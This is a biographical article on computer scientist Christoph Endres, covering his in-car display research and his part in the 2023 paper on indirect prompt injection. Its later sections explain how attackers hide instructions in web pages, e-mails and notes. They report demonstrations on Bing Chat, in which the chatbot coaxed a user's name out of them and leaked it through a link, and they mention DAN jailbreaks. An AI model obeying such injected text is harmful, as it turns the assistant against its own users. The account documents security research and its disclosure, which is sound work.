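# Christoph Endres: computer scientist and managing director of sequire technology

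## Education and AI research in Saarbrücken, 1994 to 2012

Christoph Endres (born 1971) is a German computer scientist and the managing director of sequire technology, an IT security company that he co-founded. He is best known for co-writing *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023) with five others. The paper introduced "indirect prompt injection", a way to take over AI applications through the text they read. Endres came to security late, and *Talk with Dr. Christoph Endres* (2024), a lecture announcement from the Center for European Research in Trusted AI (CERTAIN), describes him as "originally an AI researcher". He worked on older kinds of AI: image search on the early web, rooms full of networked devices and, above all, software that selects what a car shows its driver.

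A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that continues or answers the text it receives. An LLM-integrated application is a product, such as a search assistant, in which an LLM reads outside data or calls other software. Prompt injection is text that makes an LLM follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. In the indirect form, the LLM retrieves this text from a web page, document or e-mail. Endres has spent most of his career in Saarland, a small state in south-western Germany. He studied at Saarland University in Saarbrücken and did his research at the Saarbrücken site of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). His career did not involve the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, also in Saarland, until the 2023 paper.

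### Student and researcher at the DFKI

In the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, *PRESTK* (Endres, 2012), Endres thanks his colleagues since 1994 at the DFKI and at the university chair of Wolfgang Wahlster, the AI researcher who later supervised his doctorate. Endres was still a student in 1994, and he signed the thesis for his first degree on 22 May 1999. That degree was the Diplom, then the usual German degree in computer science and roughly equal to a master's.

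That thesis, *Personal Picture Finder* (Endres 1999), described a "softbot", a program that carries out errands on the web. The user typed in a person's first and last name and got back photographs of that person. The program sent out many web requests in parallel and ran a fast, rule-of-thumb analysis on the images it received. Endres later called it one of the first image search engines on the web. He credits Wahlster with the idea. The work was part of the DFKI's research on information assistants for internet users.

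He next worked on ubiquitous computing, the computer scientist Mark Weiser's 1991 proposal that computers should disappear into everyday objects so that people use them without noticing. In 2003 Endres published a software architecture for managing the devices in a room equipped this way. It served FLUIDUM, a research group at Saarland University under Andreas Butz that fitted out a desk, a room and a building with hidden hardware. Such projects needed a layer of software between the devices and the applications, and many groups had already written one.

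In *A Survey of Software Infrastructures and Frameworks for Ubiquitous Computing*, Endres, Butz and MacWilliams (2005) compared 29 systems, including FLUIDUM's own. They wrote it for researchers new to the field, who could use it to choose an existing framework or to look around before designing another. They sorted the systems into three families: augmented reality, which lays a virtual layer over the physical world; intelligent environments, which have sensors and processors built into them; and distributed mobile systems, which spread the work over several portable devices. Each entry covers the same criteria, including the people and effort behind the system, its programming language, network protocols, components and public availability. According to the entry on AR Toolkit, a library that locates printed markers in a camera image, recognition gets worse as the number of possible markers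 grows, so the library does not scale well to thousands of them. Endres and his co-authors describe the survey as broad and "necessarily not very deep". They do not rank the systems, and they list them alphabetically within each family to avoid any appearance of judgement.

Endres's page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists papers from the following years on user interfaces in science fiction films, messaging for staff work and expressive characters for computer games. The work on game characters came from a DFKI project in which a visitor played poker, using real cards with radio tags, against two animated opponents whose gestures and voices changed with their luck. By 2011, most of the listed papers are about cars. One from that year describes "Geremin", a device that detects a driver's small hand gestures through changes in an electric field.

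Endres's work on cars was closely related to his work on rooms. He argued that a modern car is already an intelligent environment, with assistance systems all around the driver and considerable computing power on board. Unlike an instrumented living room, a car moves, its surroundings change by the second, and its user has to concentrate on driving.

### PRESTK and the problem of the crowded dashboard

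Endres began his doctorate in January 2010, aged 38 or 39, and planned to finish in three years. He submitted the thesis on 20 November 2012 and defended it on 19 December. The reviewers were Wahlster for artificial intelligence, Stefan Panzer for sports and training science, and Albrecht Schmidt for human-computer interaction.

The thesis starts from the observation that cars contain more and more systems that present information to the driver, each working without regard to the others. The first bottleneck is the small screen and the set of loudspeakers they share, and the second is the driver's attention. Even messages that fit on the screen may be too much for the driver to take in.

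The first bottleneck was a practical problem in simTD (short for "safe intelligent mobility, test field Germany"), a German project that tested cars exchanging messages with each other and with roadside stations. From August 2012 it ran a field test around Frankfurt with 120 cars and 450 drivers, with a goal of 40,000 hours of driving by the end of the year. Every car had the same eight-inch touch screen, with a main area for warnings and a strip of small symbols above it. More than a dozen independent functions, including obstacle warnings, traffic-jam alerts and roadwork information, could request the screen at any time. The DFKI built the interface software, and Endres developed the part that resolved conflicts between these requests. He credits colleagues, especially Sandro Castronovo, with some of the programming.

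### The scheduling algorithm

Each message in the system has a start time, an end time and a priority. Two messages are in conflict when they need the same part of the display at the same time. Endres treats the removal of such conflicts as a search through a tree. The root of the tree is the set of conflicting messages as they stand. Every branch applies one change to one message: show it later, show it earlier, shorten it or cancel it. A node without any conflict is a solution. Every change carries a penalty,

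p(m, t) = d(m) · prio(t) · Δ,

where d(m) is a fixed weight for the type of change m, prio(t) is the priority of the message t, and Δ is the size of the change in time. The penalty of a solution is the sum of the penalties along its branch, and the best solution is the one with the lowest sum. In other words, the schedule should disturb important messages as little as possible.

In an example with numbers from the thesis, messages A and B each last four seconds, have priority 80 and are due on the main screen from second 26 to second 30. Message C, with priority 60, follows from second 33 to 37, and another message starts at second 38. Delaying B by four seconds would make it run until second 34 and overlap with C, so C first has to move one second later, to the slot from 34 to 38, where it just fits. If d is 1 for every shift in time and Δ counts seconds, the penalty is 80 · 4 + 60 · 1 =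 380. Showing A four seconds early instead would also mean moving up four messages of priority 40, which fill the screen without a gap from second 10 to second 26. This gives a much higher penalty of 80 · 4 + 4 · (40 · 4) = 960. Cancelling B would also end the conflict, but at a high penalty.

The simTD software can also show a message in less space, instead of changing when it appears or dropping it. Each danger warning has two display strategies. The preferred one uses the main area and the symbol strip, and the fallback uses only the strip.

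The search always yields an answer, because cancelling all messages but one removes any conflict. It is also an "anytime" algorithm, meaning it produces a first solution quickly, replaces it whenever it finds a better one, and can stop at any point with the best so far. Both properties matter in a moving car. To keep the tree small, the software drops any branch that is already worse than the best known solution and any that repeats an earlier branch in a different order.

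Endres had wanted every function that was not critical to safety to announce its messages five seconds ahead, allowing four seconds for the message on the screen to finish and one for scheduling. On the test ground, almost none of the functions could do so. He therefore wrote a second version of the search that starts from the current state of the screen and a single incoming request. He also dropped a method for working out which messages belong to a conflict, because messages in real traffic were never dense enough to require it.

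### System situation awareness

Endres approached the second bottleneck through aviation psychology, using Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness. In this model, a pilot or other operator keeps track of events in three steps, by perceiving the elements of the situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Endres claimed that the car needs a counterpart, which he named "system situation awareness". At the first level, the software assesses the driver's mental load and the complexity of the waiting messages. At the second, it stores these values in a user profile and in the messages themselves. At the third, it estimates how a planned message will affect the driver.

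Mental load is hard to measure while driving because questionnaires interrupt the driver and most bodily measurements are too intrusive for everyday use. Endres proposed estimating it from the speed of the car, the number of objects in view and the messages of the last few moments. He assumed that the effect of a message fades linearly over time. He had no evidence that the fading is linear, and he says there was no model in the literature to copy.

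A procedure called Annotated Complexity Estimation (ACE) estimates how complex a message is. It takes a structured description of a screen, gives each element a value and adds the values up from the smallest parts to the whole. A label starts at 0.1, with 0.5 more for text and 0.4 more for an icon, so a label with both counts 1.0. Three such labels in a panel with a frame and a title come to 3.4, because the frame and the title add 0.2 each. The simTD options screen totals 9.3. A message can have several versions, each with its own value, and the scheduler adds these values and the driver's estimated load to its penalties. On a demanding stretch of road, the simpler version then has the lower penalty.

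### Three experiments

Endres tested the scheduling algorithm on twelve cases based on recorded drives, including vehicle data and messages between cars. They covered country roads, motorways and city streets, plus an unrealistically crowded version of each. On an ordinary desktop computer, the search typically found its first solution within a few milliseconds. After 50 to 100 milliseconds, it had found the best possible solution or one very close to it. Running the search to the end took far longer and used a great deal of memory, for little gain. In the cases that ran for more than two and a half seconds, it found the best solution within the first 14 per cent of the running time, and mostly within the first 5 per cent. Endres therefore advised stopping early. These results are good evidence that the method is fast enough. However, "best" here means the lowest penalty under weights that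 the developers chose, and the experiment did not test whether drivers benefited.

The second experiment was meant to show that speed and visual clutter make driving mentally harder. Five people sat in a real car in front of three projection walls and changed lanes on command as fast as they could. The simulated road had no, some or many billboards, and the car travelled at 40 or 120 km/h. Endres used reaction time to measure mental load. The average reaction times were as follows.

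| Billboards | 40 km/h | 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,380 ms | 1,387 ms |
| Some | 1,344 ms | 1,464 ms |
| Many | 1,126 ms | 1,783 ms |

Endres wrote that the results clearly confirmed both of his hypotheses, that reaction time rises with speed and that it rises with the number of billboards. The table only partly supports this. At 120 km/h the billboards slowed the drivers' reactions by almost 400 milliseconds, but at 40 km/h the drivers reacted faster the more billboards there were. Endres acknowledged this reversal and suspected a training effect. He checked the second runs of the three people who took the test twice, but the pattern remained, and he had no other explanation. The test had only five participants, so the reversal may be due to chance.

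The reversal has a consequence for what he built on these data. For a demonstration in the simulator, Endres condensed the results into a formula:

reaction time = 1380 + n · (1.625 · v − 115),

with n the number of billboards, v the speed in km/h and the result in milliseconds. At 120 km/h each billboard adds 80 milliseconds. At 40 km/h each one takes 50 away, and the sign changes at about 71 km/h. Below that speed, which includes all city driving, the formula treats a cluttered street as easier on the driver than an empty one. That is the opposite of what the thesis set out to show. For the PRESTK software itself Endres drew on a more detailed collection of data from the same set-up.

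The third experiment compared the complexity values with human ratings. In an online study, participants saw 30 screenshots of the simTD interface in random order and rated the complexity of each from zero to ten. Endres does not state how many people took part. He set ten screenshots aside and used the other twenty to adjust the weights in ACE, which had until then been based on expert opinion. A small program raised or lowered one weight after another as long as the match with the ratings improved.

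| Correlation with average rating | Original weights | Adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 screens used for adjustment | 0.828 | 0.900 |
| 10 screens set aside | 0.782 | 0.822 |

A correlation of 1.0 would mean that the calculated values and the ratings lie on a single line. The original weights were already fairly good, and the adjustment also helped on screens that had not been used to make it, though by less. Most weights barely changed, except the one for the frame around a panel. The experts had expected a frame to make a screen easier to take in, but the adjusted weights count a framed panel as more complex than an unframed one. Endres concluded that the weights were broadly applicable. Ten screens from the same interface are limited evidence for that, but within simTD the estimate clearly tracked people's ratings. This is the more convincing of the two studies with human participants.

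To show the parts working together, Endres fitted a BMW with two extra screens and drove it around the Saarbrücken campus. One program supplied traffic warnings and another gave facts about the buildings and sculptures along the way. PRESTK chose between them based on the car's speed, the number of buildings in view and the messages already shown. The demonstration did not measure how drivers fared. Endres notes in his conclusion that the situation-aware additions came too late for the simTD field test. He outlined the trial they would need, which would record real traffic situations, ask professional drivers what the screen should have shown, and compare their answers with the software's choices.

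## The founding of sequire technology and the 2023 collaboration

Endres moved from AI research to IT security some time after defending his thesis in December 2012. CERTAIN's 2024 biography of him covers the move in one sentence and dates his start as managing director of sequire technology to 2021. The company may be older. The biography, Endres's lecture slides and CISPA's account of the collaboration don't give its founding date, the names of any other founders or his employer from 2013 to 2021. As a GmbH, a German limited company, sequire has to file its founding documents and the names of its managing directors with the public commercial register, which is the most likely place to find the missing dates and names.

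The company's name joins "security" with the Latin verb *quire*, "to be able". *Sequire Technology*, a profile in Sortlist's online agency directory, lists seven people in Saarbrücken and describes the firm as part of a software group called N4 that offers security consulting, training and implementation. The firm does not manage this profile, which has been online only since 2025, so it may not reliably show the firm's size and doesn't cover its early years. By August 2023, sequire also advised customers on the secure use of AI systems, according to the CISPA press release *Security vulnerabilities in AI chatbots uncovered through successful cooperation between CISPA researchers* (Koltermann, 2023). It is unclear whether the firm offered this advice before its work on prompt injection or because of it.

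### From an idea to a paper in about a week

The firm came to LLM security through its employee Kai Greshake, who in February 2023 had the idea that LLM-integrated applications could be attacked through the outside data they read. Microsoft had presented a new version of its search engine Bing, with a built-in chatbot, on 7 February, and newspapers soon reported that the chatbot was behaving oddly. When someone asked it to look up a user who had written a critical post about it, it retrieved the post and became hostile towards that user. In the first version of their paper, *More than you've asked for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues treat this as an accidental indirect prompt injection, and they wanted to know what an attacker could do deliberately.

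In Koltermann's press release of 16 August 2023, Endres recalled that the firm had found "competent contacts at CISPA" only a few hours after Greshake's discovery, and he praised the researchers there for working without bureaucracy. Sahar Abdelnabi, then a researcher at CISPA, said in the same release that Greshake and Endres approached the centre in mid-February. The group ran successful first experiments and wrote up the results within a week. Abdelnabi said they hurried because the topic was so prominent at the time.

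The surviving dates fit this account. Greshake created the public repository for the project's code, *New ways of breaking app-integrated LLMs* (2023), on 19 February. The paper's first version is dated 23 February and cites a news article from 17 February, so the authors were still working on the text within six days of that date. A week before 23 February is 16 February, which matches "mid-February". Only Endres's recollection supports the "few hours" between the discovery and the first contact.

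### Confirmation on real products

The first version of the paper was quick work. Greshake and colleagues ran most of their attacks on a chat program they had built with an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 generation. The program's search and e-mail functions returned prepared content and never reached a real system. Two small tests involved real products. In one, the researchers influenced the suggestions of GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, but the effect shrank considerably inside larger programs. In the other, they manually pasted an article with an instruction in the middle into ChatGPT. They wrote that they could not verify whether the products then in use were vulnerable, because they had access to too few of them.

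Endres later wrote more bluntly about this stage in his slides for a lecture in Zweibrücken on 23 May 2024, *Gezieltes Kompromittiern von Sprachmodellen* ("Targeted compromise of language models") (Endres, 2024). He wrote that all the attack scenarios were speculative when the group first published them, and that the group ran its tests under laboratory conditions it had created itself. This description is slightly too harsh given the Copilot test, but it is fair for the rest.

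The group confirmed its suspicion in spring 2023. According to Abdelnabi, it tested the attacks on real applications after the release of Bing Chat and of GPT-4, which OpenAI published in March, and then studied the threats in more depth. Bing Chat had launched before the first version of the paper, which already mentions it, so Abdelnabi probably meant the time when the group could use the chatbot for its own tests. The revised paper of May 2023 reports working attacks on Bing Chat. Endres told his audience in Zweibrücken that the group had speculated about a flaw in February and had been right.

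### The five collaborators

In 2023, Kai Greshake gave his affiliations as Saarland University and sequire technology. Endres credits him with the discovery, and the project's code is in Greshake's repository. Greshake has since left the firm. According to his author page at the chip maker NVIDIA, *Kai Greshake*, he is a former penetration tester, someone who breaks into systems on their owners' behalf to find weaknesses, and now works at NVIDIA on making AI deployments safer. The newer of the two articles on that page, about AI agents that write and run code, is dated 3 November 2025 in the company's list of posts, *Security for AI*.

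Sahar Abdelnabi was the main contact on the academic side and is the only CISPA researcher who describes the experiments in the press release. According to a footnote in the revised paper, Abdelnabi and Greshake "contributed equally". Abdelnabi told Koltermann that working with companies and start-ups gives researchers more perspectives on how people use these models in practice.

Shailesh Mishra was at Saarland University and is listed third on the paper's first version, ahead of Endres. Little else is on record about Mishra's part. The press release names the other five authors but not Mishra.

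Thorsten Holz and Mario Fritz were professors at CISPA and are listed last among the authors, as senior researchers in computer science usually are. Koltermann names both as participants in the project but doesn't describe what either did. Fritz coordinated the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), an EU-funded research network. ELSA paid for part of the work on the first version, and the findings reached EU policy discussions through the network. Fritz used the occasion to argue that Europe should catch up with the global leaders in AI and treat safe and trustworthy AI as an advantage of its own.

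### Publication in five steps

The authors presented the work five times in 2023, under three titles.

| Date | Form | Title | Name listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Preprint, first version | *More than you've asked for* | Greshake |
| May | Preprint, revised version | *Not what you've signed up for* | Greshake |
| July | Poster at an ICML workshop | *Not what you've signed up for* | Abdelnabi |
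| August | Talk at Black Hat | *Compromising LLMs: The Advent of AI Malware* | Greshake |
| 30 November | Paper at the AISec workshop | *Not what you've signed up for* | Abdelnabi |

A preprint is a paper that its authors put online themselves, without waiting for a journal or conference to accept it. In May, the paper's content changed along with its title. The first version's subtitle described an analysis of "novel prompt injection threats", whereas Greshake and colleagues (2023) now wrote of compromising "real-world" applications. They had replaced the older model in their own test programs with GPT-4, added the attacks on Bing Chat and classified the threats systematically.

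Abdelnabi, Greshake and colleagues showed their poster at a workshop on trustworthy chatbots at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main academic conferences on AI. Black Hat is an industry conference where security professionals present new attacks. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *18th August 2023*, an entry on his link blog, credited the Black Hat talk to "Kai Greshake and team" and called the accompanying paper the most thorough review of prompt injection attacks he had seen. Neither Willison nor Koltermann names the speakers, so their accounts do not show whether Endres was one of them.

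The last step was publication in the proceedings of the 16th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec) in Copenhagen, where the paper by Abdelnabi, Greshake and colleagues (2023) fills pages 79 to 90. Researchers would normally cite this version as the formal publication.

Endres's 2024 slides show the paper's title page with a banner reading "AISec Best Paper Award 2023". The workshop's bibliographic record lists no prize, but such records rarely do. As a co-author, Endres has an interest in the award, but he was also in a good position to know about it. The award is plausible, though his slides are the only evidence for it.

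### Credit among six authors and three institutions

Sources credit the finding differently. The announcement of Endres's lecture at the DFKI in June 2024 states that "sequire technology" published and demonstrated the vulnerability in February 2023, and credits sequire with the work behind a later warning by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Koltermann, writing for CISPA, states that "the CISPA researchers" published the same vulnerabilities that month. Each account omits the other side, although both texts are more accurate elsewhere. The biography in the lecture announcement describes Endres as "part of the team" that found and analysed the flaw, and the headline of the CISPA press release mentions cooperation. Endres opened his Zweibrücken slides with the names of all six authors and called the work joint research by sequire, Saarland University and CISPA.

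The paper supports that last description. Three of the six authors belonged to CISPA, one to the university, and one, Endres, to sequire. Greshake belonged to both the university and sequire. The company employed two of the six authors, including the one who had the idea, so it can fairly claim a large share in the discovery, but not sole credit for the publication or the demonstrations.

It is harder to tell how far the work had gone when sequire approached CISPA. Endres spoke of Greshake's "discovery" and said that the researchers at CISPA "evaluated, confirmed and further developed his results". According to Abdelnabi, Greshake and Endres brought a "hypothesis" and an initial idea, and the first successful experiments came afterwards. Greshake may well have tried something out informally before the first meeting, in which case both accounts are right. He created the repository several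 days into the collaboration, so it does not show what he had done before. The first version of the paper does not list individual contributions, and its footnote on equal contributions covers only Greshake and Abdelnabi. That footnote explains why the two swap places at the head of the author list from one publication to the next.

The six authors were not the only people to see the danger. Greshake's repository opens with a comment that the writer Gwern Branwen made in a discussion about Bing Chat on LessWrong, an online forum. Branwen compared retrieval by a language model to downloading unsigned code from the internet and running it with full privileges, which is close to the paper's central idea. The repository does not date the comment, so it does not show that Branwen came first, but it does show that the idea was circulating among people who followed these systems. The authors called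 it a "grey area" whether they had found a completely new vulnerability, since it was already well known that prompts could easily change a model's behaviour. They claimed that the route through retrieved data was new and that theirs was the first systematic study of what attackers could do with it.

Little is documented about Endres's own part in the work. He ran the company where Greshake worked, and the two of them started the collaboration by going to CISPA together. He is listed fourth of six authors in the first version, on the ICML poster and in the AISec proceedings, but his place in the list is little evidence of how much he did. In the copy of the press release that CISPA sent out through the science news service idw, *Successful cooperation between CISPA researchers and IT company sequire technology* (2023), a photograph shows him with Abdelnabi and Fritz as "the cooperation partners".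 These sources do not show whether he designed any of the attacks, ran experiments or drafted parts of the text, and he has not claimed the discovery for himself.

Endres and Greshake also wrote a chapter together on the security of language models for *KI-Revolution der Arbeitswelt* ("The AI revolution in the world of work"), a German book edited by Michael Groß and Jörg Staff. The book came out on 14 May 2023, the same month as the revised paper.

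## What the 2023 paper showed and who acted on it

An LLM receives its input as one continuous text. When a search assistant answers a question about a web page, the application combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the page's text into that input. Conventional software can keep a program separate from its data, but an LLM has no firm boundary between the two. Its instructions are also ordinary language, so it may follow a command that appears anywhere in the input. Developers can mark where the page begins and ends, which makes the model less likely to follow commands in the page but does not rule it out.

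Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a page about growing tomatoes. The page's owner has added a sentence, in white letters on a white background, asking any AI system that reads it to answer in rhyme. The user cannot see this sentence, but the application fetches it with the rest of the text, and the summary may well rhyme. The owner needed no access to the user's computer, the conversation or the model. The user could notice the rhyme, but would probably suspect nothing if the hidden sentence had asked for a recommendation of a particular shop.

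Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's program. The comparison helps explain how much damage is possible, because an attacker who controls the model can use any function the application has given it. The attacker could make a model that only writes summaries produce false ones, or use a model that also handles e-mail to leak its user's correspondence.

### Routes and threats

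The paper describes four routes for injected text. In a passive injection, the attacker puts the text where an application is likely to find it, such as on a website, in a social media post or in a public code library, and may use search engine optimisation to push the page up the results. In an active injection, the attacker sends the text, for instance in an e-mail that an assistant will process. In a user-driven injection, the attacker tricks someone into copying a passage from the attacker's website and pasting it into a chatbot without noticing the extra words. In a hidden injection, the attacker disguises the text, for instance by encoding it, placing it inside an image or using a short text that makes the model fetch a longer one. A hidden injection can also be passive, active or user-driven.

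The group classified the threats by the harm they do rather than by technique, so that the classes would still apply when techniques changed. The six classes are information gathering, fraud, malware, intrusion (gaining a foothold in the user's systems), manipulated content, and attacks on availability, which make a service slow or useless. The table shows the main tests in each.

| Threat | On the group's own application | On a real product |
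|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Coaxing a user into giving their real name | The same, on Bing Chat |
| Fraud | None | A false prize offer with a link to a fake login page, on Bing Chat |
| Malware | An e-mail that the assistant forwards to the user's contacts | Harmful links in answers, on Bing Chat |
| Intrusion | Remote control, and reinfection from stored notes | Altered code suggestions, on GitHub Copilot |
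| Manipulated content | None | False summaries, slanted answers, blocked sources and undisclosed advertising, on Bing Chat |
| Availability | None | Time-outs, empty answers and useless searches, on Bing Chat |

### Demonstrations

Besides search and e-mail, the group's own chat program had mock functions for opening web pages, reading an address book and storing notes. In one test, the injected text made the model save part of that text in the notes. After the researchers reset the program, it answered normally until the user asked it to look up the last conversation. It then read the notes and began to talk like a pirate, a harmless effect the researchers had chosen to make the takeover visible. In the e-mail test, the model read an incoming message, looked through the address book and forwarded the message, which could then spread to other people's assistants like a computer worm written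 in English prose.

These tests show that a model would follow such text when an application gave it the necessary functions. They can't show whether a commercial product would have allowed this, because the researchers wrote the application themselves.

The tests on Bing Chat are the most important evidence in the paper. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 and could be opened in a sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, where it read the page the user had open. The researchers put their text into comments in the code of web pages on their own computers. Browsers don't display such comments, but the chatbot read them. Because the pages were stored locally, the group could test a real product without leaving anything on the public web for other people's chatbots to retrieve.

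In one session, a researcher played a user who asked about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about the user's plans and job. When it learned that the user was a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to a supposedly exclusive website. The link's address contained the name in altered form, as a way of getting it to the attacker. The injected text had set the goal but had not suggested any topic or method of persuasion.

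At the time, Bing Chat's filters ended the session when a user typed the kind of text used to get round its rules, but the chatbot followed such text when it came from a web page. In most cases it kept following the injected text for the rest of the conversation.

The group also got Bing Chat to give distorted answers. It denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. After an instruction to avoid *The New York Times*, it said the newspaper had lost its credibility, and in one session it supported this with an irrelevant article about Twitter removing the newspaper's verification badge. In another test, the injected text made the chatbot replace the letters in its search terms with look-alike characters. The searches then returned nothing useful, and the chatbot sometimes made up an answer and cited the unrelated results as its sources. Instructing it not to search at all often worked.

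The paper gives no success rate more precise than "often" or "in most cases". Greshake and colleagues did not count how many attempts worked across repeated trials, different wordings or different user questions. They left this to future work, arguing that success is hard to measure in a conversation that changes with every reply. They ran their own application at the setting that makes a model's answers most repeatable, so a success there is little evidence of how often the attack would work at ordinary settings. They could not control such settings on Bing Chat, and nobody can reproduce those sessions exactly.

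The group also had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or to ChatGPT's plugins, which let it use outside services. The group never put its pages online, so it did not test whether Bing's search would have picked them up, although it pointed to anecdotes of people who had placed instructions for Bing's chatbot on their personal websites. It did not try the attacks on outside users either. Some of the chatbot's attempts to persuade were clumsy, so it is unclear how many real journalists would have clicked on the link.

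A few successful attacks on a real product are enough to show that it is vulnerable. The researchers added that their texts often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes, which suggests that an attacker needed little skill. But the paper gives almost no basis for estimating the risk to an ordinary Bing Chat user in 2023.

### Priority over earlier work

Prompt injection was already known by February 2023. Greshake and colleagues cite Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro, who had shown in 2022 that a user could make GPT-3, and applications built on it, abandon their task or reveal their developer's instructions. After ChatGPT's release that November, many users shared prompts that bypassed its restrictions. In these cases the user was the attacker, and the target was the product or its developer. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user, who becomes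 a possible victim.

Any claim to have come first can therefore concern only the indirect form. The paper calls it "a completely uninvestigated attack vector" and names it by adding one word to an existing term. The best outside support is the BSI's warning of July 2023, which dates the first academic discussion of the vulnerability to February 2023 and cites the paper for it. However, the BSI may have relied on the paper's own account. Outside academic discussion, Gwern Branwen's comment on LessWrong described much the same danger, without the name or any tests. The claim to have been first to name the indirect form and study it systematically is well supported, but it is harder to show that Greshake, or anyone at sequire, was the first to notice it.

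### Disclosure to the companies

Greshake and colleagues reported the vulnerability to OpenAI and Microsoft so that the companies could act on it, a practice security researchers call responsible disclosure. Their paper does not give the dates of the reports. They justified publishing the attacks in full by arguing that a clear-cut defence would be difficult to find anyway, and that companies were releasing LLM-integrated applications so quickly that users needed to know.

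In August 2023, Koltermann wrote that vendors "such as OpenAI and Microsoft" had received the findings but had not yet been able to fix the flaw completely, because of its complexity. This wording does not rule out other recipients, but neither Koltermann nor the paper mentions a report to Google or one made directly to the BSI.

OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem on 13 June 2023, in an announcement for developers that the BSI later quoted. OpenAI described a working exploit in which untrusted data from a tool made the model perform unintended actions, and referred to "open research questions". It advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to have users confirm any step with real consequences, such as sending an e-mail or making a purchase. The passage does not identify who created the exploit, so it is not proof that OpenAI was responding to this group. Microsoft's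 reaction is less clear. It had limited the length of Bing Chat's conversations in early 2023 because of the chatbot's unsettling answers, not because of injected text.

### The BSI's warning

The BSI published *Große KI-Sprachmodelle* ("Large AI language models"), a position paper on the opportunities and risks of LLMs, on 3 May 2023. On 18 July it issued cybersecurity warning 2023-249034-1032, which deals only with indirect prompt injection. The BSI describes the flaw on its website as "an intrinsic vulnerability" of LLMs in applications.

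According to the BSI's *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023), the English translation of the warning, the risks are serious, and their extent depends on what the model can do in a given product. In the BSI's examples, an attacker could manipulate a summary or, if the LLM runs as an autonomous agent that carries out tasks by itself, break out of its sealed-off environment and take full control of the computer. The BSI called its examples credible and had reproduced some of them. It said users can rarely detect an attack by looking at the source, because the injected text may be in font size zero or in the transcript of a video, and a web server can send chatbots a different page from the one people see.

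The BSI advised companies to carry out a systematic risk analysis and targeted penetration tests when they build an LLM into a product. It recommended excluding insecure sources or having a person approve critical actions, giving the model only the functions it needs, and making its actions reversible or confining them to a sealed-off environment. The BSI also pointed out that human approval can fail, because a manipulated chatbot may produce convincing reasons for the user to authorise something harmful.

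Endres told his audience in Zweibrücken that the warning was based on "our research". The warning's bibliography largely supports this, since the paper is the only academic work among its five entries. However, the BSI gives two other reasons for issuing the warning in July: more and more people were presenting working attacks on the internet, and language models were spreading quickly into applications. Some of the warning's examples, including the agent that breaks out, also go beyond what Greshake and colleagues demonstrated.

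Koltermann goes further and writes that the February publication led the BSI to publish its position paper. The BSI confirms only that it addressed the attack in the position paper after academia had first discussed it. The February publication may well have influenced that part of the text. But the position paper covers language models in general and appeared five months after ChatGPT, so the BSI would probably have written one anyway. The term "indirect prompt injection" has at least entered official German usage. The BSI's statement (*Stellungnahme*) to the German parliament lists it among the attacks specific to AI.

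### The OWASP list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit known for its ranked lists of security risks. Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at Contrast Security, wrote the first draft of its list for LLM applications alone over a weekend in spring 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future* reports that by version 1.0 he was leading 15 core members and more than 100 active contributors.

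OWASP (2023) already ranked prompt injection first in version 0.5 of its top 10 list, a preview released in July that distinguished direct from indirect injection. Prompt injection stayed first in version 1.0, which Security Affairs' *OWASP Top 10 for LLM* reproduces, and in version 1.1 of 16 October.

Endres's slides say that the list's first entry is based on the group's research and that Greshake helped write the list. OWASP's documents confirm that Greshake was involved in the drafts. Versions 0.5 and 0.9 (OWASP, 2023) name Greshake under "Core Team & Contributors", but version 1.1 does not. Version 1.1 (OWASP, 2023) still cites the paper and two of Greshake's blog posts among its twelve references on prompt injection. One of the posts is about injecting prompts into a résumé, and one of OWASP's examples also involves a manipulated résumé.

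Endres is the only source for his account of the ranking's origin. OWASP says that team members wrote up 43 threats and reduced them to ten in several rounds of voting, and it does not credit the result to any single paper. The entry also covers direct prompt injection, which others had described before. Endres's statement is reasonable for the part of the entry about indirect prompt injection but too broad for the ranking as a whole.

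Prompt injection is still first in the 2026 edition of OWASP's top 10 security risks for LLM applications, published on 4 August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the disclosure of sensitive information second and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs, third. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that relatively few recorded incidents involve prompt injection.

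For this edition, OWASP (2026) checked its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency. Prompt injection therefore seems to rank first more because of practitioners' judgement than because of the number of recorded incidents. Prompt injection may be undercounted, since victims often cannot see the injected text and may record only the resulting damage.

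## Endres's public positions and his role since 2023

In 2024 Endres gave two public talks on prompt injection: the lecture in Zweibrücken on 23 May, and one on 11 June at the DFKI in Saarbrücken, where he had once worked as a researcher. Both were billed in their subtitles as showing how easy it is to hack AI. He sets out his views in most detail in the Zweibrücken slides, which he ends by recommending the book chapter he wrote with Greshake.

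### Three levels of threat

Endres divides the threats into three levels and calls the first "model misalignment". At this level there is no attacker. A model invents facts or repeats biases from its training data, and users who don't know its limits believe the answers. In AI safety, the term usually means that a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.

At the second level, direct prompt injection, the user tries to make the model drop its safeguards. Endres pointed out that instructions for putting a chatbot into "DAN" ("Do Anything Now") mode were easy to find online, and that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had automated this kind of attack.

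The third level is indirect prompt injection. Endres told his audience that it would be "a catastrophe" if outsiders could inject malicious prompts. He argued that applications connect models to other software and internal data, that one compromise would affect a great many users, and that the models' uses include legal advice, security assistants and military systems.

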